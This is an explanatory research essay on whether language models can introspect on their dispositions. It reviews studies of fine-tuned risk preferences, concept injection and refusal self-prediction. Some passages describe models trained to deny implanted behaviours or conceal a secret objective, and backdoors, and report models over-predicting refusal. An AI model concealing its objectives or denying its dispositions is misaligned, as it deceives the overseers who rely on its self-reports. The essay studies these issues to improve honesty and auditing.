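# Partial introspective access in language models, and why "cannot report" versus "will not report" is too simple

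## The two usual explanations of a false self-report and what they assume

A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When people ask a model about itself, such as what it prefers or whether it would lie under pressure, its answer is a self-report. Some self-reports concern a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Researchers can check these reports against the model's behaviour, and the two often match poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved across nine evaluations, asked the models to predict their own rates, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = +0.04). Researchers who study introspection in language models want to know why such reports go wrong, and whether the accurate ones come from anything more than good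 guessing.

In a simple case, developers fine-tune a chat model, continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. In every example the model picks a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. No example describes the model as a gambler. After this training the model takes the risky option almost every time, but when asked whether it is risk-seeking, it answers no.

Most of this story comes from real experiments. Betley and colleagues devised the risky-choice set-up in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated it with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, asking it afterwards for a one-word preference between risk and safety, or for a self-rating from 0 to 100. The model reported its preference correctly in their runs, and they classified all of its test responses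 as self-aware. The false "no" in the story differs from that result but is plausible. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes accurate reports of a trained preference emerging with sustained fine-tuning, so there may be a stage when a model has the preference but does not yet report it accurately. Developers can also train the denial in directly. The makers of AuditBench trained its 56 test models not to confess to implanted behaviours such as sycophancy or a covert geopolitical loyalty.

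The gambler's "no" has two usual explanations. The first is that the model may lack introspective access, the capacity to report a fact about oneself because that fact, or the state that realises it, causes the report. In that case, nothing connects its taste for gambles to its answer, and the "no" is a guess, maybe just what assistants usually say about themselves. The second is that the model may have access, but something makes it misreport. The cause usually proposed is reluctance, a tendency, mostly produced by training, to deny or withhold certain self-reports whether or not they are true. The two-way classification is the view that every false self-report has one of these two explanations.

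The two explanations call for different training. If the model lacks access, training has to give it the ability to report. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. If the model has access and denies it, training has to make it honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used 770 short examples to train GPT-4.1 to give some false answers to factual questions and then admit them when asked. The habit carried over to a very different setting, in which the model's instructions told it to conceal a secret objective. When asked directly, the original model never admitted having one, and the retrained model nearly always did. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to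 0.98. OpenAI has tried something related, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). Its models write a separate confession after the main answer, and the reward for honesty does not depend on how well they did the task.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training makes a model more likely to confess its objective only if the model can put that objective into words. In their tests, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model almost certainly had access to it. The gambler's preference is in its weights, where the model may not have the access that honesty training requires. One of their side experiments also suggests that access matters. They trained GPT-4.1 to disown its wrong answers to very hard questions, which it reliably got wrong but presumably believed it had answered correctly. With this training, honesty mostly no longer carried over to hidden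 objectives, which suggests that a model trained to confess to errors it can't recognize learns something other than honesty.

A natural way to test either remedy is to ask the model about a disposition that played no part in the training, but the model could fail because it cannot report the disposition or because it will not. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues built gave at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. It may have failed on the other six because it never supplied the ability to report or because the denial training persisted, and the score would be the same in both cases.

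### Four premises

People who sort false self-reports this way rarely write down what they are assuming. Reconstructed, the argument needs four premises.

Premise 1: A model either has access to a disposition or lacks it.

Premise 2: Whether it has access is the same in every context, whatever the wording of the question and whoever asks it.

Premise 3: If the information about the disposition is encoded inside the model, the model has access to it.

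Premise 4: Reluctance changes what the model says and leaves its access as it was.

Conclusion: Every false self-report comes either from missing access or from motivated misreporting, and no false self-report comes from both.

Without these premises, a model's access to a disposition $d$ could take any value between 0 and 1 and could vary with the context $c$ and the model's unwillingness $u$ to report, so we would write access as $a(d, c, u)$. If access is all-or-nothing, its only possible values are 0 and 1. If it is also the same in every context and unaffected by unwillingness, $c$ and $u$ drop out, leaving $a(d)$, which has one value, 0 or 1, for each disposition. The premise about encoding adds that $a(d) = 1$ wherever the information is present in the model, so access can be established from outside.

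Suppose the gambler says no. If $a(d) = 0$, inability explains the answer. If $a(d) = 1$, only reluctance can explain it, because the assumptions rule out the alternatives. Access has no degrees, so it cannot have been too faint to shape the answer. Access does not depend on the question, so the question cannot have been the wrong one. Information anywhere in the model counts as accessible, so it cannot be somewhere the answer never draws on. The two explanations are therefore exhaustive, and they are also exclusive. A reluctant model without access counts as unable, since it has no information to withhold, and its reluctance cannot have caused the inability, since reluctance does not affect access.

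These explanations suggest two tempting rules of thumb. The first is that if an outside instrument finds the preference for risk inside the model, the model's "no" is a lie or close to one. The second is that if the model still says no once it is no longer reluctant to report the preference, it never had access to it.

Each premise has some support. Access looks all-or-nothing when a tiny change to one layer is enough to make the gambler describe itself correctly every time, although the definition of introspective awareness used by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (whose experiments are discussed below) makes it a matter of degree and context. Dispositions are stable by definition, so one would naturally expect access to them to be stable too. The adapters support the premise about encoding. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small one worked tolerably well, and they conclude that it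 elicits self-knowledge already accessible in the model, though an outsider may be able to decode information that the model can't use. The premise about reluctance is supported by some older Claude models, which performed better on introspective tasks in variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, as one would expect if the refusals had only hidden the ability. But training a model to deny something will usually alter the same weights that any access depends on, so it may change the access as well as the answer.

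### The tools

Testing these premises means looking inside the model, and a handful of techniques do most of the work.

The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The numbers at any point along the way are called activations, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

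A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations. They might record an activation vector $h$ from the gambler and from an untouched copy of the same model while both process the same questions, then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the gambler and negative for the copy. If the rule also works on new questions, the preference is decodable. However, the probe's success does not show that any later layer of the model extracts that information.

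The logit lens requires no fitting. It applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped there. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used it on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with ethical dilemmas that have two options. They compared a prompt that asks for an immediate choice with one that asks the model to predict what it would choose after reasoning at length. At each layer, they measured the difference between the two options' scores. In the example they show, the two runs diverged at layer 60.

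Reading activations does not show what they cause, so researchers change them with a steering vector and observe the effect. To make the vector $v$, they typically average the activations over prompts that involve a concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. They then add $v$ while the model runs, so that an activation $h$ becomes $h + \beta v$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. They can test whether adding a "risk" vector affects behaviour, for example by making the model gamble more, and whether it also changes what the model says about itself.

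Most of the fine-tuning in these experiments uses a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Developers freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train only a correction to it, so that the layer computes

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA\right)x,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training would adjust some 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. That turns out to be plenty for the gambler. Bozoukov and colleagues got both the preference and the accurate self-description from one rank-1 adapter in a single layer. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a reason: in many such cases the adapter essentially adds the same steering vector all the time, pushing the model towards a general concept.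 A steering vector on its own, without any adapter, produced equally accurate self-descriptions in the risk setting.

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This stage includes safety training and preference training, in which people or other models rate its answers. Much of what an assistant habitually says or denies about itself plausibly comes from post-training.

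### The first evidence that models know something about themselves

An accurate self-report is weak evidence of introspection by itself, since a model can learn the right answer from text about models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tried to address this by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's. If the first model has some private access to facts about itself, its predictions should be better, even when the other model has been trained on that behaviour.

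They asked each model questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, or whether the answer would favour the wealth-seeking option, and they allowed no written reasoning. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4% accuracy on kinds of prompt absent from the training. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy after training on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, also below GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at around 35%. In a further test, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from a different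 model, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its self-predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%).

The effect has limits that matter for the gambler. It disappeared for anything that depends on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. It also disappeared for whether the model would change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", which was the study's test of sycophancy. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Sycophancy is probably the closest thing in the study to a disposition in the ordinary sense, and the model had no advantage over an outsider in predicting it.

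Researchers also dispute what the advantage means. Binder and colleagues themselves suggested that it might come from self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and reads the property off that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeats this possibility. Self-simulation still counts as access under the causal definition, because the tendency itself produces the simulated answer, but it is very different from inspection. Song and colleagues, whose objection Lindsey reports, argue that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is simply most similar to itself. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), classifiers that see only the input can match several published introspection results. Naphade and colleagues, however, found that newer models still predict themselves better than other models predict them, without special training. Blandfort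 and Pawar found no such advantage. When they showed models the exact test items, predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did as well (+0.28) as predictions about the model itself (+0.24). An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

Betley and colleagues tested whether models can report their own dispositions, using a model fine-tuned to choose risky gambles. Asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, the model answered "Risk-seeking", although its training had contained no self-descriptions. They also fine-tuned models to write insecure code and to play a game in which the model steers a person into saying a particular word. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiments and found accurate self-description in all three settings, at rates of 100% for risk, 85% for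 code and between 56% and 66% for the word game.

It is less clear how much self-knowledge this takes. If fine-tuning has installed a vector that pushes the model towards the concept of risk, the vector may simply make the model answer "risk" when it is asked to choose between the words "risk" and "safety". The report would then have the right cause without the model having registered anything about itself.

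In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared online in 2025, Lindsey (2026) set out to exclude this by requiring four things of a report. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that the state it describes causes it. The influence must be internal, so that the model is not just drawing conclusions from its own earlier output. And the model must in some way represent that it is in the state before it says so.

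His method, concept injection, uses steering to test self-report. For each of 50 random words, he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" the word and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector representing the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector at a chosen layer from just before the question to the end of the response. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said yes, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. He needed the last condition because a steered model tends to start talking about the concept anyway and could then infer the injection from its own words.

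Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models tested claimed to detect one. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. Base models had high false-alarm rates and no net success.

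About four in five trials failed. The model often missed a weak injection, and a strong one made it rave about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes the concept appeared in the model's denial. When "ocean" was injected, one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey counts this as a failure of introspection but allows that something like a refusal impulse could have masked a real detection.

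He also tested introspection indirectly by inserting a random word into the model's response and asking afterwards whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he had injected the word's concept into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. So the model's answer seems to draw on its earlier activations, and altering those activations can produce a false report that looks sincere and shows no sign of reluctance.

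### Current states and lasting dispositions

An injected concept is a current state, present in the activations while the model answers, whereas the gambler's preference is a lasting disposition. It concerns how the model would act across many choices, and the model need not be making any of them when asked. People can report a headache reliably and still be wrong about how generous they are, and there is no obvious reason models should be different.

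Researchers use different terms for the difference between introspection on states and on dispositions. Shenoy and colleagues call them state introspection and trait introspection. Naphade and colleagues separate mechanistic introspection, which can involve a model's parameters and activations, from policy introspection, which concerns only what the model would output. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for states and call the kind of thing Binder's group measured "self-modelling". Much of the best-controlled evidence, especially from concept injection, concerns states, so we can't assume that a 20% hit rate for injected words also applies to questions about dispositions.

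A disposition may sometimes also be a current state of the model. If fine-tuning a model to take risks amounts to adding a constant vector, that state is present even while the model reads a question about itself. Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector was enough even for backdoors, behaviours that are supposed to appear only after a trigger. Lindsey takes the risk-seeking version of this result as a sign that models' awareness of their propensities rests partly on mechanisms like those in his own experiments. But dispositions acquired over the whole of training need not take such a simple form, and the state that drives a behaviour may not be the one that drives the report. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with vectors built from the models' own choices in two gambling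 tasks. Risk-taking shifted in all 16 comparisons, but the typical shift in the models' questionnaire answers about themselves was no larger than random vectors can produce.

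## Access to a disposition as a matter of degree

Many self-reports by language models are clearly better than guesses but clearly worse than what a model with full access to its dispositions could give. They can fall short in accuracy, detail or scope. Premise 1, that a model either has access to a disposition or lacks it, does not fit these reports.

Accuracy is how often the reports are right or, when they are numbers, how closely they follow the behaviour. Suppose the gambler reports a taste for risk in seven conversations out of ten, while the model without the fine-tuning does so in one out of ten. The fine-tuning has changed the self-reports, but three in ten are still wrong. Grain is how finely the reports distinguish between possibilities. The gambler might correctly report that it prefers risk but be very bad at estimating how much guaranteed money it would give up for a gamble.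 Scope is the range of dispositions that a model can report. A gambler that describes its taste for risk correctly might be wrong about whether it flatters people.

How finely a model can detect its own states is easiest to study with injected states, because the experimenter sets their strength. In an experiment from *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a model read two sentences with the same concept vector added to each at a different strength, such as 7 and 3, and had to compare the strengths. Its accuracy rose with the difference between them. If the model had exact access or none at all, its accuracy would not depend on that difference. The model could do this only for injections in early layers.

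Models often misjudge how strong their own dispositions are. Three quarters of the 24 models in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) overestimated their own altruism. Blandfort and Pawar got somewhat better predictions when they asked models which of two situations would elicit more of a behaviour (r = +0.22) than when they asked for its rate (r = +0.04). They suspect, however, that the improvement comes from knowledge about AI assistants in general.

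*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) bears on the scope of access. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. Models that described themselves as verbose tended to strike the raters as verbose (r = 0.40). For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated this trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, even the result for verbosity is uncertain, and self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12). Contreras compares the pattern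 with findings about people, whose self-descriptions best match other people's descriptions of them on traits that are easy to see and carry little judgement.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

A model's correct answer on a questionnaire could reflect access to its disposition or just a good guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor choosing a refrigerator. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training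 data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from these how heavily each model weighted each attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state their weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

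After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, their correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure the researchers could find for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Training also improved reports for new characters with no implanted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This improvement is weaker evidence of access, because a model's choices for a new character presumably reflect ordinary ideas about what people want, and the model could report more accurately by applying those ideas more carefully.

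A correlation of 0.54 suggests partial access, but a defender of Premise 1 could reply that access to each single weight is all-or-nothing. The published correlations don't rule this out, because a model that reported 54% of the weights perfectly and made up the rest at random over the same range would also produce a correlation of about 0.54. However, this reply saves the premise only by defining dispositions very narrowly, so that Macbeth's view of ceilings is one disposition and his view of floor area another. The gambler's taste for risk would likewise split into preferences about stakes, odds and types of gamble, and the model might have access to only some of them. Its access to the disposition that people actually ask about would still be partial.

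### Reports that catch up with choices

In October 2026, Plunkett, David Atkinson and David Bau followed this work up in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using open models whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to choose for 100 characters. Each character has a hidden preference vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_5)$ with one weight per attribute, and values an option $x$ at

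$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

where $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of the range for attribute $i$. The fraction is simply the option's position in that range, from 0 to 1. The character takes the option with the higher value.

Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines and gives noise a weight of −100, capacity a weight of 40 and everything else a weight of 0. The first machine is a quarter of the way up the noise range and halfway up the capacity range, so it scores −25 + 20 = −5. The second is three quarters of the way up the noise range and at the top of the capacity range, so it scores −75 + 40 = −35. He chooses the first machine, the quieter one, because it has the higher score.

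The experiment compares three vectors for each character. The true vector $p$ generated the training choices. The behavioural vector $\hat{p}$ comes from the trained model's own choices. To find it, the researchers look for the weights $w$ that best predict the model's probability of choosing option A,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i d_i}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two options on attribute $i$, as a fraction of its range. They then rescale $w$ so that its largest entry has size 100. Using the probability rather than the bare choice keeps useful information, since a model that is 98% sure of A has a stronger preference than one that is 52% sure. The reported vector $\tilde{p}$ is the average of 24 answers in which the model states the weights, each in its own conversation.

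Two correlations summarise the result:

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p}).$$

Faithfulness does not depend on the true vector, so a model that has learned the wrong preference can still report it faithfully. It also does not depend on the overall level of the reported weights, so a model that halved every weight in its report would score a perfect 1.

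At an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), one 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 on decision performance and about 0.25 on faithfulness. At a later checkpoint, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The training data contained no self-reports. Even at the early checkpoint, faithfulness varied considerably from character to character, so the model could describe some of its preferences much better than others of the same kind.

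Before any fine-tuning, every model except the smallest was more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Fine-tuning replaced the common-sense choices with random ones, and for a while the reports did not change to match. In the comparison across sizes, faithfulness began to recover only in the 32B model. Conclusions about that model's access would therefore depend on when during fine-tuning it was tested. They would also depend on how it answered, since faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout a single run that let the model reason first.

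The delay may be specific to Qwen3. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-4 models, either the two measures rose together or faithfulness stayed low. Model size mattered for Gemma-4 too, since some 31B runs combined good choices with faithful reports but no runs with the much smaller E4B did.

### Where the model stores the preference

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter's corrections from one layer after another, working from either end of the 64-layer model, and tracked where the preferences disappeared from its choices and reports. The preferences disappeared five or six layers earlier at the faithful checkpoint than at the unfaithful one. A faithful Gemma-4 model showed the same shift towards early layers.

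They hypothesize that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing ability to describe what it represents to make use of it. After pretraining, a model can already put many of the things it represents into words, and that ability presumably resides in particular layers. Activations pass through the layers in one direction, so a preference that enters after those layers comes too late to affect how the model describes itself, though it can still influence the choice between "A" and "B".

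A second experiment tested this by controlling which layers could learn the preference. When all 40 layers of the 14B model were trained, it learned to choose well but reported badly. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more faithful, and decision performance still reached at least 0.75. Training fewer layers might have helped for some unrelated reason, so they also froze early layers and trained late ones. Faithfulness was then around zero or negative. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, although it doesn't explain why the 32B model's preferences moved to earlier layers without any such restriction.

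Models without this training show a similar separation between how they take risks and how they describe themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues also built steering vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people and from broad personality profiles. These vectors shifted the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but did not shift their gambling in any. The directions that shift gambling are nearly perpendicular to those that shift self-description.

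If the storage hypothesis is right, a faithful model should use much the same components to choose and to report. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues took 32 new characters and trained two small adapters for each on identical data, one on top of the frozen early checkpoint and the other on top of the frozen late one. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only the one on the late checkpoint reported well. The researchers then increased each adapter's strength from zero to full in steps and estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this separately for choosing and reporting, which gave two lists of contributions per adapter. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which they call attribution similarity, is 1 if the components matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

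Attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful adapters, contributions to both reporting and choosing peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful adapters, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49. This fits the hypothesis well, since it seems that the reporting mechanism is at the same depth in both groups and that only the faithful adapters also have the preference there.

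These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task, then ran the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect. We would expect the two tasks to share components if the reports are grounded.

The test can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded, because the two groups' scores overlap. More seriously, every faithful adapter used one checkpoint and every unfaithful adapter used another, so the difference between the groups might come from the checkpoints and have little to do with faithfulness. A comparison within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, and across its 100 characters there was only a weak correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness (r = 0.20, with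 an interval that barely excludes zero).

### Reports that run backwards

After training, the smaller Qwen3 models (4B and 8B) chose about as well as the largest one, but their faithfulness was noticeably below zero. They tended to report relatively favourable weights for attributes that counted heavily against an option in their choices.

Neither "cannot report" nor "will not report" predicts this reversal. If a model's preferences had no connection to its reports, the correlation between them would average about zero, because the preferences were random. A reliably negative correlation means that the training did affect the reports, but in the wrong direction. Someone who knew about the reversal could even recover some of the true preferences by flipping the signs. Reluctance doesn't explain it either. Nobody had trained these models to deny anything about their preferences, and it is hard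 to see why a model would misstate how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to a washing machine's noise. The weights were random, so a consistent bias towards flattering answers could not produce the reversal.

Atkinson and colleagues do not explain the negative scores, but they speculate that preferences in late layers may somehow distort the reports, and that the small models may have only this kind of preference. They base this on the 14B model, which shows the same reversal when its late layers are free to change.

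Systematic misreporting therefore does not need a motive, so we should be more careful about inferring one when it is easy to imagine. Blandfort and Pawar found some inverted self-assessments for sycophancy. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models and found that they often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions to people who asked for advice. A wish to look good would explain both findings, though a model can produce a backwards report without any such bias. Some bias of that sort does exist. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, Blandfort and Pawar's models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a 0-to-1 scale, than the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

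### Separating sensitivity from the habit of saying no

Correlations suit numerical reports, while signal detection theory suits yes-or-no reports. This method from the study of perception separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their tendency to say yes.

Imagine that each time a reporter has to answer, it has some amount of internal evidence, which varies randomly around an average. When the thing in question is present, the average is $d'/2$. When it is absent, the average is $-d'/2$. In both cases the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reporter says yes whenever it exceeds a threshold $c$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

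$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

A hit is a yes when the thing is present, and a false alarm is a yes when it is absent. Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ and solving the two equations gives

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right].$$

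The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two averages. The criterion $c$ is how much evidence the reporter needs before it says yes, so a reporter with a high criterion tends to say no.

Suppose three developers each train 100 copies of their model to gamble, leave 100 copies alone, and ask all 200 whether they are risk-seeking.

| Developer | Gamblers that say yes | Untouched copies that say yes | d′ | c |
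|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.05 |

Developer B's gamblers deny their preference half the time, against 16% for developer A's, but they are no less sensitive. If their criterion were zero, about 85 of them would say yes. Lowering the criterion would not help developer C, because the gamblers and the untouched copies would become more likely to say yes by the same amount. A single gambler's "no" is therefore not enough to tell whether the gambler is B's or C's.

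Developer A's models have no bias, yet 16 of the 100 gamblers still give a false answer. The gamblers have access and no reluctance, but their evidence is weak enough that it sometimes falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The two-way classification does not cover these errors. Premise 1 requires $d'$ to be either zero or large enough to eliminate errors, but the theory also allows intermediate values such as 2.

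The calculation is valid only if the criterion is the same whether the thing being detected is present or absent, and it may not be. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made the model more likely to say yes to any question, including questions about factual impossibilities. Such a model will say yes more often when there is an injection, so the formula will overestimate its sensitivity.

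### Models predicting their own refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applied these formulas to refusal, a disposition that matters in practice. The study used 300 requests, from harmless educational questions to clearly harmful ones, each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. A hit is a correctly predicted refusal, so a negative criterion means the model predicts refusal too readily.

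| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama's results show why it helps to separate the two numbers. It is as sensitive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more sensitive than GPT-5.2, but it has the lowest accuracy. Its scores imply that it predicted about 99% of its refusals, but also predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it went on to answer. Llama's false reports about itself came mostly from its threshold for predicting refusal, and they made it sound stricter than it was.

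Gondil also reports that sensitivity fell by 40–75% near the safety boundary, on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. For GPT-5.2, d′ dropped from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on borderline requests it usually answered. The comparison is probably unsound, because safe requests normally provide no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate. A request counts as safe if the model refused it at most 20% of the time, which with three wordings per request normally means the model never refused it. With no refusals, Gondil's correction for extreme values, (hits + 0.5) / (refusals + 1), gives a hit rate of exactly 0.5 whatever the model predicted. Combined with GPT-5.2's 3.6% error rate on safe requests, this gives a d′ of about 1.8, almost exactly the published figure.

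Accuracy is a better guide here, and it fell near the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 97–99% on clear cases to 78–79%, and GPT-5.2 went from about 96% to 66–69%. But anyone who knew only how GPT-5.2 usually treats a given request would be right for two of its three wordings, so GPT-5.2's predictions near the boundary were about as accurate as that simple guess. Gondil rightly notes that variable behaviour is harder to predict. Some of what looks like partial access to a disposition is therefore inconsistency in the disposition itself.

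The models also differed in how well their confidence ratings separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

High sensitivity does not show that the models used any information about themselves. Almost any assistant would refuse some of the requests and answer others, and the study did not test whether another model could have made the same predictions. A more demanding task gave a worse result. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking Claude Opus 5 to write questions it would refuse yielded far fewer usable ones than generating questions from a few examples and screening them.

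### Could common sense explain the accurate reports?

Accurate self-reports may come from what a model has read about AI assistants and what people like. Partial accuracy would then measure how typical the model is.

For ordinary dispositions, the evidence largely supports this objection. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, the models' predictions fitted their own behaviour (+0.27) barely better than other models' behaviour (+0.25). The average of other models' self-reports predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own self-reports did (+0.35 against +0.24), and the average of other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (+0.53). Yet models often had distinctive behaviour to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to one model ranged from about 4% on a test of knowledge to about 97% on tests of how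 agents follow policies. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar failure with grammar, where a model's judgements of sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Common sense does much less to explain the implanted preferences, because no one could use it to predict that Macbeth wants low ceilings when a random number generator made the decision. The models also reported their weights and made their choices in separate conversations, so they could not have inferred the weights from the choices. Fine-tuning may leave some of a model's original preferences in place, and the model could guess those from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this explanation by putting the same questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without the fine-tuning. These reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.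 For a similar reason, they used the intended weights, not the weights the models had learned, as the correct answers when training the models to report. Otherwise the models might have improved just by learning to report the common-sense preferences they still had.

The early checkpoint of the 32B model had presumably been trained on just as much text about washing machines as the late one, and it chose nearly as well, so common sense can't account for the rise in faithfulness from 0.25 to 0.83 between them.

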